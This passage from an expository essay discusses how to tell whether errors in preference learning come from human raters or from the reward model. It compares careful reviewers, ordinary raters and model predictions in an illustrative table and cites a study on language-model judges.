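With a list of features, researchers could in principle apply GEM to raters and reward models separately, treating the choice between two answers as the "action". If wrong doses affected the raters' choices but not the reward model's, the blind spot would be the model's. If they affected neither, the raters' inattention would be the more likely cause.

GEM does not work as it stands without a list of named features, because it recognises a blind spot by finding many errors that share a feature. It also requires the best action in every situation. For raters, that would mean knowing which answer is better, which their choices were supposed to establish.

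A comparison of three judgements could replace part of this. Developers could take a sample of pairs and give them to careful reviewers with more time, reference works and the means to check each claim. They could then compare the reviewers' choices with those of ordinary raters and with the reward model's predictions. For a pair in which one answer really is better, the results might look like this:

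| Careful reviewers prefer it | Ordinary raters prefer it | Reward model's prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | The reward model has a blind spot |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | The raters overlook the difference, and the model has learned to do the same |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | The raters overlook it, but the model has learned it from other data |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | The raters are misled, for example by style, and the model copies them |

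In the second and fourth rows, the developers should change how they collect choices before they change the network. They could show raters the sources for each claim or highlight the sentences that differ. Xing likewise suggests testing how extra time, information and AI assistance affect what can be learned from choices. A merge can still go unnoticed in the second row, because an encoder that drops the difference gives the same prediction as one that has learned to ignore it. A probe trained on the careful reviewers' choices could tell these two cases apart.

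This comparison needs no list of features, but it finds only what the careful reviewers notice. Replacing them with language models would be cheaper, but two models, like two image encoders, may agree only because both miss the same thing. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several models judge whether an article supported its summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%), yet both models did worse than a specialised model trained on human judgements.

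Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a person failed to see a difference or saw it and didn't care. GEM assumes that the decision maker wants what the observer considers best, so it would classify a cook who deliberately leaves out the salt as unable to see it. The simplest way to find out with a rater is to point out the difference and ask them to choose again. If the rater now picks the right dose, the first choice was an oversight. If not, the rater and the reviewers disagree about what makes an answer good.
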